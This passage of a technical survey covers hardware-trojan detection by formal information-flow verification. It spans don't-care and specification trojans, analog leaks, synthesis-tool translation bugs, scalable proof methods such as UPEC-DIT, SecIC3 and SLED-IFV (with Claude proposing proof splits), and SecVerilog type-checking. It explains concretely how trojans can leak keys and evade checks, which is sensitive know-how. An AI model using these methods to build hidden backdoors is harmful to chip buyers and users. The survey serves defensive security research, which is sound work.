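The x's let the synthesis software choose any result for command 11, which can save gates. If a dishonest supplier writes `2'b11: tmp = key;` instead, the circuit outputs the key on that command. The trojan doesn't need a rare trigger, because the specification doesn't define a result for command 11 and no property covers it.

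Two of the methods described earlier have trouble detecting this trojan. The trojan has no memory, so a check that compares two copies given equal inputs finds equal outputs. A noninterference check from the key to the output fails even on a trojan-free design, because command 01 uses the key. Excluding command 01 from the check would expose the trojan, but the engineer has to think of excluding it.

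Large designs have many such gaps. Fern and colleagues mention the signals in a processor's floating-point unit during a branch instruction, the data lines of an idle bus, and unused register fields. Their check needs a signal x and a condition C under which the value of x should not matter. If f stands for the design's outputs and registers, a solver looks for a solution to

C ∧ (f[x→x₀] ⊕ f[x→x₁]),

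where f[x→x₀] is f with x replaced by x₀. A solution is a case in which C holds and two values of x lead to different results.

Fern and colleagues tried this check on an adder unit of 839 gates and a serial-port controller of 5,829. The trojan in the adder received four secret bits over the bus during idle cycles and stored them in an unused register field. The check found the trojans in both designs and raised no false alarms on the clean versions. It took less than a second for the adder and about nine seconds for the controller. However, someone has to list the pairs of x and C, and Fern and colleagues describe that step as far from complete.

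### Measuring whether a set of assertions is complete

Engineers often write a specification as assertions, which are machine-readable rules of the form "if this happens, that must follow". *Is a formal specification complete?*, from the University of Cambridge, points out that a list of assertions may still allow behaviour the designer knows is wrong, and that it is unclear when to stop adding assertions. In *Evaluating Code Coverage of Assertions by Static Analysis of RTL*, Athavale, Hertz and Vasudevan measure how much of the source code the assertions cover. In *Lets be Formal While Talking About Verification Quality*, Sood, Scaria and Seligman inject faults and check whether formal verification detects them.

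A low score does not necessarily mean that something is wrong. Fern and Cheng (2019), in *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots*, cite an earlier study in which the properties of a bus protocol scored very low because the protocol deliberately leaves most behaviour to the designer. They therefore combined a completeness measure with the solver check. Their program simulates the design and records, for each signal, the cycles in which at least one assertion is checking it. It summarises the other cycles as conditions, such as "the valid signal is low", and a solver discards those it can prove harmless.

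In the main experiment, several blocks share two 8-bit adders over AXI4-Lite, a common on-chip bus. ARM, which publishes the bus standard, supplies 48 assertions for it. Each adder register has room for 32 bits but uses at most 8. The trojan lets two malicious blocks exchange data through the unused bits. It writes to those bits only when the bus's "write valid" signal is low and a four-bit control signal is all ones, which never happens in a normal write to the adders.

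Neither the clean nor the infected system violated any of the 48 assertions. In the clean system, the program found 31 unchecked conditions for 17 bus signals in 3.9 seconds. The solver took another 1.4 seconds and cleared 27 of them. Of the remaining four, two were false alarms and two involved read data that could change during reset, which a trojan might exploit. In the infected system, the solver also flagged the write data and the control signal when "write valid" was low, and its solution included the all-ones value.

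The method also found an ordinary bug in another design, a queue that returned random data if one block read from it while it was empty and another block was writing to it. But the program counts a signal as checked whenever any assertion about it is active, however weak. If an assertion only requires data to stay constant until the receiver is ready, a trojan could still choose which data to send. The results also depend on how thoroughly the simulation exercised the design.

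### Don't-care conditions in a fully specified design

Even a proof against a complete specification can miss a trojan. In *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built trojans around combinations of internal signal values that the logic can never produce. For example, if p is a AND b, and q is a AND NOT b, then p and q are never both 1. A circuit that outputs a key bit when both are 1, and the correct result otherwise, computes the same function as the clean circuit, so an equivalence checker correctly passes it. The key leaks only if a physical fault makes p and q both 1.

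Synthesis software may remove trojans of this type as redundant logic. Hu's group inserted 588 of them into a benchmark circuit of 2,476 gates. Three optimisation scripts of increasing effort left 359, 171 and 22 in place, and a stronger setting removed them all. But most optimisation works only on the logic between registers, so it can miss redundancy that extends across them.

*Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find these trojans. The method converts the design into FPGA lookup tables, simulates it with random inputs, and lists the tables for which some combination of inputs never occurs. In an infected AES core, every signal switched normally, so a search for inactive signals would have found nothing. The new method marked 128 tables, all part of the trojan.

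A solver then proved that the two trigger signals are never both 1, even though the trojan was present, so the proof was not evidence of a clean core. The method was less convenient on an RSA core, where it marked 1,113 tables, only one of which was malicious. Most of the others shared a reset input that stayed constant during the simulation.

A noninterference check might also work if it lets the solver start the registers at any values, including the impossible combination. This would help only where the key should not affect the output at all, and it could raise more false alarms.

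Trojans can similarly hide in a state machine's unused state codes. For example, storing five states in three bits leaves three codes unused. Dai and Yavuz, in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, search RTL and netlists for such trojans without using a golden model.

### Premise 2: the specification is honest

An attacker could also change the specification itself. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni give several examples in *Trojans in Early Design Steps*. A smart card's specification might require less frequent key updates, which makes the key easier to recover from physical measurements. A specification that adds a pseudo-random generator to an encryption engine would justify extra output pins, which a dishonest designer could later connect to key bits. An attacker could also specify that a certain circuit is rarely active, so that engineers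 dismiss a detection tool's warning about it.

When a trojan is in the specification itself, the RTL, netlist, layout and chip all follow from that specification, so they agree with each other and comparing them does not reveal the trojan. A proof that the design meets its specification also succeeds. Polian and colleagues consider these trojans extremely hard to detect because there is no trusted "golden" specification to compare against.

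This may be too pessimistic for leaks, because a buyer can require some properties whatever the specification says. If the buyer requires that the key affect only the ciphertext, a debug port that exposes the key will fail the check. But the smart card with infrequent key updates would pass, because its key does not flow anywhere new. An attacker with enough influence could also add a permission for the debug port, so someone other than the author should review every permitted flow.

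In most proof-carrying schemes the buyer writes the specification, so this attacker would have to work for the buyer or influence the people who do. That is plausible, because customers, engineers and marketing staff may all contribute to the document in what Polian and colleagues call a "somewhat chaotic" process. They recommend careful review by the whole team. Comparing later versions with the approved one will reveal changes, but there is no such check for the first draft. A public standard such as AES defines what the cipher computes, but not which debug ports the chip has or how often the key changes.

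### Premise 3: the model includes the leak

RTL does not describe power consumption, radio signals or analog voltages, so a proof about RTL cannot rule out leaks through them. A failed proof may still expose the digital logic behind such a leak, as with the AES trojans that the two-copy method detected.

Analog circuits give an attacker extra room because their specifications allow a range of values. Manufacturing varies, so a radio transmitter may be slightly stronger or weaker than intended and still pass its tests. The trojan mentioned earlier, which sends the key by varying the transmission power, can stay within that range. To catch such trojans, Bidmeshki and colleagues gave analog components rules for passing on the secrecy labels of their Coq proofs:

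- A sensitive value on a transistor's gate, its control terminal, makes the other two main terminals sensitive, and sensitivity also passes between those two.
- Resistors, capacitors, inductors and diodes pass sensitivity in both directions.
- A node connected to the power supply never becomes sensitive.

Their tool represents each component as a small Verilog module with these flows. For a larger block, such as an amplifier, the engineer can use one rule for the whole block. The results were:

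| Design | Trojan | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| AES core with radio transmitter | none | succeeded |
| AES core with radio transmitter | varies the carrier frequency with the key | failed |
| AES core with radio transmitter | varies the transmission power with the key | failed |
| heart-signal circuit | reveals activity level on a digital output | failed |
| analog-to-digital converter with DES encryption | none | succeeded |
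| analog-to-digital converter with DES encryption | leaks one bit of each reading through transmission power | failed |

The most complex designs took about 30 minutes to check. Bidmeshki and colleagues saw no false alarms, but they report results for only two clean designs. Their rules treat even a switched-off transistor as a path, so a larger design might well trigger false alarms.

A proof can also miss a trojan that its model omits. The carrier-frequency trojan consists of extra transistors inside the transmitter's pulse generators, and an ordinary block-level model of a pulse generator does not include them. The block-level proof could fail only because Bidmeshki and colleagues had added the leak to the model by hand. A buyer who did not know about the trojan would have needed the transistor-level version to detect it.

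Even that version leaves out some routes, such as the supply current, because of the rule about the power supply. Signals can also leak between neighbouring wires, and the proof covers this only if an engineer first extracts the unintended electrical connections from the layout. An engineer can ask for a proof about an internal node, but has to know which node to suspect.

### Premise 4: the tools are sound and the chip matches the source

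The software that prepares a design for proof can make mistakes, as with converters to Coq and programs that extract circuits from bitstreams. After the proof, the design still goes through three conversions. Polian and colleagues discuss which checks could find a trojan added at each one:

| Conversion | Possible source of the trojan | Check |
|---|---|---|
| RTL to netlist | synthesis software | equivalence checking or simulation |
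| netlist to layout | layout software | layout-versus-schematic comparison |
| layout to chip | foundry | optical inspection, functional tests, side-channel measurements |

A successful equivalence check proves that the netlist computes the same function as the RTL, even if the synthesis software was malicious. Polian and colleagues warn that the checkers cannot handle circuits of every size. Simplifying a large circuit to make the check feasible might also remove the trojan from the model.

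The checker also has to interpret the source correctly. In *Lost in Translation*, Solt and Razavi (2025) found 20 translation bugs in four open-source design tools, including the simulator Verilator and the synthesis program Yosys. An attacker can use such a bug to write an expression that should always be 0 but becomes 1 after translation. If a backdoor works only when the expression is 1, a proof could correctly show that the backdoor is off in the source, even though it is on in the synthesised chip. Solt and Razavi used a translation bug to hide a backdoor in CVA6, an open-source processor. An equivalence checker should detect the mismatch unless it misinterprets the expression in the same way.

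The information-flow tool CellIFT guarantees that it misses no flow, but a summary of *Lost in Translation* adds that these bugs sometimes break this guarantee. The tracking rules are still sound, but the software that simulates or synthesises the shadow logic may not follow them.

Another weak point is the library of standard cells, the ready-made gates from which synthesis software builds a netlist. In *SynFuzz*, Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) altered a library so that the software would select compromised cells over others, and produced a malicious version of the or1200 processor with it. Cadence Conformal, a leading equivalence checker, did not detect the change. A checker needs a description of what each cell does, so a false description could cause errors in both the checker and the synthesis software.

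Saravanan and colleagues propose simulating the RTL and the netlist on the same inputs and comparing the results. The method found seven new synthesis bugs in three processors and an encryption core, but it could still miss a trojan with a rare trigger.

An attacker could also tamper with the tools after the buyer installs them. Polian and colleagues think a large vendor is unlikely to sell malicious software, because discovery would devastate its business. They find it more realistic that an attacker would break into a design company's network and replace a tool or stop the verification software from running. Mavurapu, Shan and colleagues (2023) found that design tools contain bugs that attackers can exploit directly. Checking a proof certificate on a separate, well-protected computer would reduce this risk for the proof, but not for the later conversions.

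The conversion from netlist to layout is probably the easiest to check. Layout-versus-schematic tools are efficient and widely used, and they report any deviation between the two. Analog blocks are often exempt, so engineers have to inspect them by hand.

A trojan that the foundry adds leaves the source, netlist and layout clean, so the buyer has to examine the chip. One way is to take a chip apart, reconstruct its layout and compare that with the original. According to Hu and colleagues, this could take years for a modern chip with billions of transistors, and it destroys the chip.

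If the foundry changed the masks it uses to print every chip, destructively inspecting one chip might be enough to find the trojan. If only one chip in 1,000 has the trojan, inspecting 20 this way gives a 2 per cent chance of including an infected one. Measuring power consumption or signal delays leaves the chips intact, but normal manufacturing variation can hide a small trojan's effect.

The buyer can also add circuitry that monitors the chip while it runs, which Polian and colleagues call expensive but effective against foundry trojans. *SCARF* (2024) describes a way to turn existing verification assets into security checkers for this threat. Polian and colleagues doubt that many foundries would risk inserting a trojan, since a foundry is easy to hold accountable and cannot quickly move its equipment.

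## Why proofs become hard on large designs, and methods that shorten them

Each register bit doubles the number of states a design can have, so a circuit with n register bits has up to 2ⁿ states. Engineers call this growth state explosion. A two-copy miter contains every register twice, so it has up to 2²ⁿ states. For the 4-bit counter, that means 16 states for one copy and 256 for two. The CVA6 processor has 682,849 register bits, and its miter has nearly 1.4 million.

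The formula also grows with the length of the search, because bounded model checking adds a copy of the circuit for every clock cycle. A miter already holds two copies of the design, so searching it for 100 cycles takes 200 copies. Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware*, note that a practical design can easily need thousands of cycles to reach all its states, while a checker may manage only a few cycles on a large design.

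However, a solver can reason about many states at once. For the clean counter, three short checks on the condition "count is even" covered every run, and a 64-bit version would also need only three. The difficulty of a proof depends more on whether such a condition has a simple form and how hard it is to find than on the number of states.

### Size and difficulty

Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *SecIC3*, tried to prove for ten open-source designs that secret data cannot affect a chosen output, usually the signal that marks an operation as finished. These are six of their results with ABC-PDR, a widely used version of IC3, and a limit of one hour:

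| Design | Gates in miter | Registers in miter | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest-common-divisor unit | 836 | 38 | 74.3 s |
| cache | 5,630 | 718 | 1,419 s |
| floating-point multiplier | 18,128 | 512 | no proof |
| Sodor processor | 51,063 | 4,004 | 5.0 s |
| Rocket processor | 123,774 | 9,026 | 4.0 s |
| secure enclave | 1,199,964 | 2,866 | no proof |

The greatest-common-divisor unit has less than 1 per cent as many gates as Rocket, but its proof took more than 18 times as long. A modified version of the same solver took 1.9 seconds to prove the enclave, which has many gates and both encrypts data and does arithmetic on it. No version of the solver proved the floating-point multiplier.

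The SLED-IFV paper by Dai and colleagues traces hard proofs to two causes. One is that the solver must discover which signals stay equal across the copies. For example, when both copies of a processor run the same constant-time program on different secrets, their program counters, stall signals and bus requests match in every cycle. An engineer expects this, but the miter contains only two sets of bits, so the solver has to establish each equality from the gates.

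The other cause is arithmetic that is irrelevant to the property. A small counter may determine when a multiplier finishes, but the miter still contains two complete multiplication circuits working on different numbers. Multiplication is a common bottleneck for formal tools, and the solver may work on it for hours without getting closer to a proof about timing.

### Proofs that cover a single clock cycle

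Deutschmann and colleagues avoid long searches by proving that no single clock cycle can make the copies diverge. Their method, UPEC-DIT, is for data-oblivious hardware, in which the data cannot affect control outputs such as "result ready" or a bus request. The engineer divides the registers into a control group C and a data group D. If u and v are states of the two copies, and u′ and v′ their states one cycle later, the solver has to prove that

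C(u) = C(v) implies C(u′) = C(v′),

and that the control outputs agree too, whenever both copies receive the same control inputs. The data inputs and the registers in D may differ in any way.

Both copies leave reset with equal control registers, and no clock cycle can make these registers differ, so they stay equal however long the chip runs. A rare trigger does not help an attacker, because the solver can start from any state, as in the two-copy trojan check.

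The difficult part is finding C. The engineer works as follows:

1. Put every register in C and run the check.
2. If the counterexample shows a difference in a register that only holds data, such as a pipeline buffer, move that register to D and run the check again.
3. If a control register or a control output differs, report a leak.
4. If the counterexample starts from an unreachable state or uses an instruction that the software will avoid, add an invariant or an assumption, and put all the registers back in C.
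5. When the check succeeds, prove that the registers in C are equal after reset and that the invariants hold there.

Moving a control register to D by mistake cannot make a leaky design pass, because the difference spreads through the design in later rounds until it reaches a control output, where the check fails.

For a core that computes SHA-512 hashes, the first counterexample showed differences in two buffers for intermediate results. After several rounds, only five of the 37 registers remained in C, including the busy flag and the round counter. One operation takes 97 cycles, but the solver never had to analyze a full operation. Deutschmann and colleagues say an experienced engineer can complete the procedure in under an hour.

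They also tested BOOM, a processor that executes instructions out of order and has more than 500,000 register bits. Some proofs that followed its pipeline for seven cycles took over 20 hours. The one-cycle proof took 5 seconds each for the integer and floating-point pipelines.

Removing large modules, such as caches, from the miter accounted for part of the reduction in its size. The solver then checks that each removed module's inputs are equal in both copies. As long as they are, it can assume that the outputs are equal too, provided the module starts in the same state in both copies. This reduced the BOOM miter to about 47,000 register bits and the CVA6 miter to about 24,000.

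The 5 seconds covers only the final check, not the earlier rounds or the engineer's time on them. The proof also excludes branches, division and misaligned memory accesses, so a trojan that acts only during those operations could remain. An excluded case can also point to a weakness in the design. On Ibex, Deutschmann and colleagues found that a mode meant to make timing independent of data still split each misaligned memory access into two requests, so an observer could learn something about a secret address by counting requests.

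### Sorting the registers by simulation

An engineer can spend weeks or months reading counterexamples for a complex processor. *FastPath* (Deutschmann, Meza and colleagues, 2025) reduced this work by using taint simulation to choose most of the data registers.

FastPath begins with a graph of every connection in the RTL along which information might flow. If no path leads from the data inputs to the control outputs, the proof is complete. Otherwise, FastPath taints the data inputs and simulates the design on ordinary or random tests. Registers that become tainted go into D, and the rest form the first guess for C. The solver then runs the one-cycle check on that guess.

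| Design | Inspections with UPEC-DIT alone | Inspections with FastPath |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 core | 33 | 0 |
| CVA6 division unit | 12 | 3 |
| cv32e40s processor | 30 | 19 |
| BOOM processor | 185 | 24 |

The hash core needed no inspections because the graph contained no path from its data to its control outputs. On BOOM, simulation found 163 of the 177 registers that data could reach. The gain was smallest on cv32e40s, a processor for security applications, because most of the work there was writing invariants and deciding which instructions to exclude. All the designs needed little computer time. Simulation took one or two minutes, and a one-cycle check took less than 10 seconds once the tool had loaded the design.

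The simulation does not have to be thorough. If no test reaches a trojan's trigger, the registers that the trojan would taint stay in C, and the one-cycle check then fails. A poor set of tests therefore means more inspections for the engineer but does not weaken the proof.

FastPath also found a previously unknown leak in cv32e40s. The values an instruction was working on remained visible on the memory interface even when the processor was not accessing memory. The valid signal was low then, so a correctly working memory would ignore the values, but a malicious block on the same bus could read them. Deutschmann and colleagues worked with the processor's developers on a fix.

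FastPath also treats only control outputs as observable. For an encryption core, its proof therefore rules out a trojan that leaks the key through timing, but not one that puts the key on the data output.

### Teaching the solver about two copies

An engineer chooses the equalities in UPEC-DIT. In SecIC3, Tan and colleagues instead changed IC3 so that it finds equalities more easily by itself.

IC3 keeps a series of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂, … Each Fₖ contains every state the design can reach within k cycles, and usually some that it cannot. When Fₖ contains a state that violates the property, a SAT solver checks whether any state in Fₖ₋₁ leads to it. If none does, IC3 removes the violating state from Fₖ, along with as many similar states as it can. If one does, IC3 first tries to remove that earlier state. The proof is complete when two neighbouring conditions are the same, because that condition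 is an inductive invariant. A supplier can ship this invariant as a certificate.

IC3 describes each group of removed states by a cube, a list of bits with fixed values. Cubes are a poor way to express equality. Suppose a register r has n bits, and r₁ and r₂ are its versions in the two copies. To establish that they are always equal, IC3 has to remove two cubes for every bit i:

- r₁[i] = 1 and r₂[i] = 0
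- r₁[i] = 0 and r₂[i] = 1

To prove that two n-bit registers, r₁ and r₂, are equal, IC3 has to remove 2n cubes, or 128 for 64-bit registers, and each may require a search through earlier states. SecIC3 adds a one-bit register, neq, that is 1 when r₁ and r₂ differ. IC3 can then prove the equality by removing only the cube neq = 1.

IC3 often fails to use the new bit. SecIC3 therefore looks for one of the two patterns above in each cube, replaces it with neq = 1, and uses the SAT solver to check whether the larger group of states is still unreachable. If a cube contains m such patterns, SecIC3 can replace them all at once with one query, or one at a time with m queries. Trying every combination finds the most unreachable states but can take 2ᵐ queries.

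SecIC3 also uses the symmetry of the miter. If the copies can reach the states u and v, swapping their secrets makes them reach v and u. So whenever IC3 removes a cube, it can also remove the cube's mirror image without a new search.

Tan and colleagues added these changes to ABC-PDR and to rIC3, which won the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition. SecIC3 proved eight of the ten designs, running 2.0 to 49.3 times as fast as the better unmodified solver. It extended the checked range from 62 to 103 cycles for the floating-point divider, but only from 14 to 15 for the multiplier.

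The speedups are for the fastest SecIC3 configuration on each design, which an engineer would not know in advance. A poor choice can be slower than the unmodified solver. On the cache, unmodified ABC-PDR took 1,419 seconds, but two configurations that used neq bits without symmetry found no proof within an hour. Tan and colleagues recommend always using symmetry with the neq bits. A buyer with enough processors could run all the configurations at once and stop when one succeeds.

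### Equalities that hold only in some states

Some useful equalities hold only under certain conditions. Suppose a register called `buf` holds secret data while a unit is computing, and the unit overwrites it with a public status code before the "send" phase. The two copies of `buf` can differ during the computation, so SecIC3 cannot remove `neq = 1`. The proof needs the copies to be equal only when the phase is "send".

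Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification*, let IC3 work with facts of this kind. If g is a condition on the control state, their method asks IC3 to remove

g ∧ neq.

If IC3 succeeds, the two versions of the register are equal whenever g holds. If it fails, the method discards the guess. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the method never assumes that the registers are equal.

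The method guesses g from the cubes that IC3 produces while attempting the proof. A cube that contains neq = 1 often also contains bits of a counter or state machine, and the simplest version uses those bits as g. When no single cube contains the complete condition, the method counts how often each control bit appears, selects the K most frequent, and tries all 2ᴷ combinations of their values.

Dai and colleagues tested their method on the ten SecIC3 designs and two small designs built to require equalities of this kind, with a limit of 30 minutes. It proved two designs that SecIC3 could not. The floating-point divider took 80.0 seconds with ABC-PDR and 34.2 with rIC3, and `normacc`, one of the new designs, took 89.5 and 61.1 seconds. On the other designs, the largest speedup over SecIC3 was 10.8-fold.

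The extra guesses can also slow an easy proof. With rIC3, the proof for Rocket took 5.4 seconds under the best SecIC3 configuration, but between 123 and 227 seconds with guarded equalities alone, and one combination with symmetry found no proof. The floating-point multiplier remained unsolved. Dai and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic makes it hard, and better guesses about equality would not change that.

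### SLED-IFV: a language model proposes, the solver decides

SLED-IFV, from the same group, handles both the arithmetic and the missing equalities. A language model reads the RTL and proposes how to split the proof. A model checker proves the parts, and only its result can lead to acceptance. In the LEON3 experiment, by contrast, engineers chose the lemmas by hand.

#### Replacing a module by a short law

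One way to split a proof is to replace a complicated module with a short law about its inputs and outputs. Masked encryption hardware is a good candidate. To hide a secret bit from someone who measures power consumption, a masked circuit stores the bit as two random-looking shares whose XOR is the real value. A masked AND gate receives a as a₀ ⊕ a₁ and b as b₀ ⊕ b₁, along with a fresh random bit r. Leaving out its registers, it computes

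c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ r,
c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ r.

The random bit cancels when the shares are combined, which leaves

c₀ ⊕ c₁ = (a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = ab.

If the observation is the real product, the rest of the proof needs only this law. SLED-IFV replaces the masked circuit with a summary whose output shares can take any values that satisfy the law. The solver must then prove that the original circuit obeys the law and that the design with the summary satisfies noninterference. Since the summary allows everything the original circuit can do, the two proofs together cover the original design.

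The summary does not conceal a trojan in the module it replaces. If the trojan breaks the law, the proof about the original circuit fails. If it uses an output that the law does not restrict, the proof that uses the summary fails whenever that output can affect the observation, because the summary lets the output take any value.

The floating-point divider in the tests repeatedly multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor until the denominator is close to 1. It uses a different law, which gives a minimum for how many leading ones the denominator gains in each step, so the rest of the proof needs no multiplication.

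#### Supplying equalities

The model can instead propose control signals that should be equal in both copies, such as counters and valid signals. The solver must prove these equalities together with the original property, so an incorrect one makes the proof fail. SLED-IFV can also combine equalities with a summary.

A control program runs the procedure and gives the model the source, observation and assumptions, lists of candidate modules and signals, and the results of some short solver runs. The model chooses a split and writes the files for it. The control program rejects any file that changes the property, adds an assumption or presents the property itself as a helpful equality.

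Before accepting a summary, SLED-IFV also tests a deliberately false law, which must produce a counterexample. If the false law passes, the test is faulty and the proof of the real law can't be relied on. The leaky miter described earlier provides a similar check on the whole proof. When a step fails, the control program sends the model the type of failure and the counterexample.

#### Results on nine tasks

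The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the solver was ABC-PDR:

| Task | Split | Solver alone | With the split | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masked multiplier | summary | 39.3 s | 0.84 s | 47 |
| floating-point divider | summary | 281.4 s | 7.1 s | 40 |
| masked adder | summary | 1,224 s | 2.0 s | 603 |
| step of the Keccak hash function | summary | 1,459 s | 59.0 s | 25 |
| PicoRV32 processor | equalities | 212 s | 57.7 s | 3.7 |
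| Ibex processor | equalities | no proof in 12 h | 55.8 s | not known |
| HMAC core, `hmac` | equalities | 502 s | 21.7 s | 23 |
| HMAC core, `hmac_shadone` | equalities | 8,020 s | 26.0 s | 310 |
| small masked cipher | both | no proof in 12 h | 13.8 s | not known |

On the small cipher, neither kind of split could replace the other. With only the summary or only the equalities, the solver still found no proof in 12 hours.

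These times include the solver's work on the accepted split but exclude the language model's time and any failed attempts. One pass by the model took about 25 seconds on average, and most tasks needed one to four passes. Counting a single pass would reduce the speedup for the masked adder from 603-fold to about 45-fold. For the masked multiplier, splitting would save little time if one pass were counted and would take longer than not splitting if two were. A few extra minutes would hardly matter for Ibex.

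Dai and colleagues compare SLED-IFV only with unmodified ABC-PDR. SecIC3 and guarded equalities also help a solver find equalities, so SLED-IFV's gain over those methods might be smaller on the four tasks that needed only equalities.

Solver feedback improved the results of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its first attempt at nine tasks, the model chose the right kind of split every time but picked the wrong module or signals in three, so the solver accepted six proofs. After the control program reported the failures, the model corrected them and the solver accepted all nine proofs. Short solver runs also helped the model recognise designs that leaked or were already easy to prove. It handled all 30 such trials correctly with this information, but only 6 of 30 without it.

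SLED-IFV cannot correct a badly chosen property or assumption, and may simply complete the wrong proof sooner.

### Leak reports without a prover

A language model can also analyze the design itself. *LLM-IFT* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) gave models the source code one module at a time, following the connections between modules. For each module, the model described where sensitive data came from and where it went. It then combined these descriptions into a report on whether the complete design leaked sensitive data, without a solver to check the result.

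With the designs divided into modules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 classified every one correctly. Without the division, GPT-4o was right about 64 per cent of the time and raised many false alarms. Qwen Plus and Llama 3.3 each scored 81.25 per cent with the division. Qwen's false-alarm rate was 25 per cent and Llama's was 37.5 per cent, based on eight clean designs and eight leaky ones. If the scores refer to the same 16 designs, Qwen flagged two clean designs and missed one leak, and Llama flagged three clean designs.

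A perfect score on so few designs is weak evidence that the models would find a carefully hidden trojan. Many of the designs came from Trust-Hub, which has been public for years, so the models' training data may have included the code or its documentation. Newer models would probably do better, but their answers would have the same form. An engineer can check a reported leak by following the path the model describes, but has nothing comparable to check when the model reports no leak. SLED-IFV avoids this problem because the model proposes a step in a proof, which the solver can test.

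### Cheaper proofs for software

Language models have already reduced the effort needed to prove properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

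OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of generated inputs. Software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq). A typical compiled program had 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

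EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs use a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Proofs now take less effort to write, and this should carry over to proofs about RTL. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proof scripts suit language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. This also applies to proofs about circuits, such as the existing Coq proofs for purchased cores. Claude's proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, just as a buyer who checks a bitstream does not have to trust the design tools.

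The properties are harder to carry over to hardware. "The program does not crash" is a useful requirement for almost any library, and the fuzz tests provided a starting point. A hardware test bench usually does not specify which signals must stay independent of a key, so someone has to choose the source, the observation and the permitted flows for each core. Noninterference also compares two runs, whereas a crash is visible in one, so its proof needs facts that link the two copies of the design.

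The libraries' bugs were presumably accidental, while a trojan's author can design it to satisfy an obvious requirement. A library with a backdoor that copied passwords to an attacker could still end normally on every input and so pass the same proof. The limit on input size would also leave a gap in hardware, where a trigger can wait for more data than the limit allows. The software proofs also assume that the processor executes each instruction correctly, so they offer no protection against a trojan in the processor.

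## What has been verified: processors, accelerators and switches

Much of the work in a noninterference proof is finding which signals a secret cannot affect. The designer often knows this already and can record it as labels in the source code. A compiler can then check the labels much as an ordinary compiler checks data types. This method, called type-checking, has covered more of a processor in a single check than solver-based methods have, but only on processors written or adapted for it.

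### How type-checking works

*A hardware design language for timing-sensitive information-flow security* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) introduced SecVerilog, which adds security labels to Verilog signals. Two earlier languages, Caisson and Sapper, require designers to rewrite their RTL, which *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) describes as impractical. Both also rely partly on extra circuitry that blocks forbidden flows while the chip runs. SecVerilog instead reports forbidden flows as errors before fabrication.

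A label can depend on the value of another signal, so the same wires can carry public data at one moment and secret data at another. In simplified notation, a unit that serves both kinds of job might read:

```
input  {low}        domain;   // 0 = public job, 1 = secret job
input  {D(domain)}  in;
output {D(domain)}  out;
reg    {high}       key;

if (domain == 1) out = in ^ key;
else             out = in;
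```

Here D(0) is low and D(1) is high. Each assignment gives the checker one condition to prove. The label of the new value, combined with the labels of any signals that decide whether the assignment happens, must be at or below the label of the target. For the first assignment, the condition is

domain = 1 ⟹ D(domain) ⊔ high ⊑ D(domain),

where ⊔ takes the higher of two labels. When `domain` is 1, both sides are high and the condition holds. Now suppose a supplier adds a trojan that outputs the key during a public job if `in` equals a magic value. The condition for that line requires high ⊑ low, which is false, so the code does not compile. The checker doesn't have to find the magic value, because it rejects the assignment wherever the trigger might allow it.

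A register with the label D(`domain`) may hold secret data when `domain` changes from 1 to 0. The change lowers the label but leaves the data in place. The checker therefore applies an extra rule to registers. It compares the register's contents with the new label and passes the design only if the circuit clears or overwrites the register when `domain` changes.

The labels on a module's ports act as a contract. The checker checks the module's internals against those labels once. When a larger module uses that module, the checker only has to compare the labels of the connecting wires with those of the ports. Most of the conditions it checks involve only a few signals, so the work depends mainly on the length of the source code and hardly at all on the number of states or the length of a trigger.

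A successful check amounts to an inductive invariant for a two-copy miter, namely that signals with low labels have equal values in both copies. The solver-based methods have to search for these equalities, but here the labels supply them. A supplier could ship the labels with a core, like a certificate. If the buyer sets the labels on the outermost ports, wrong labels inside the core can cause false alarms but can't hide a leak. The main disadvantage is imprecision. A checker that only combines labels would reject `key[3] ^ key[3]`, as taint tracking does.

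### Type-checked processors

In *Verification of a Practical Hardware Security Architecture Through Static Information Flow Analysis*, Ferraiuolo, Xu and colleagues (2017) applied type-checking to a simplified multi-core version of ARM TrustZone, which divides a system into a secure world and a normal one. They had to extend the type system to do this, but they describe the programming effort as modest. The labels also helped them detect vulnerabilities, including several of a kind known from commercial processors.

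A year later, Ferraiuolo, Zhao and colleagues (2018) checked a more complete processor, HyperFlow, which is a modified single-core version of Rocket with a floating-point unit, branch prediction, caches and virtual memory. Earlier processors with verified information flow had only two or four fixed security levels, and most did not let the levels communicate. HyperFlow's operating system can assign security labels while the processor runs.

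HyperFlow stores each label as a row of small numbers. Under the confidentiality rules, data may flow from one label to another only if each number in the first is less than or equal to the corresponding number in the second. For example, if one customer has the label (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), neither customer's data may flow to the other. Data computed from both gets the label (1, 1).

Hu and colleagues point out that hardware usually has far more objects to label than software does. HyperFlow's language, ChiselFlow, reduces this work by inferring the labels inside each module, so designers label only the ports. Ferraiuolo and colleagues say that type systems can check an entire design in seconds.

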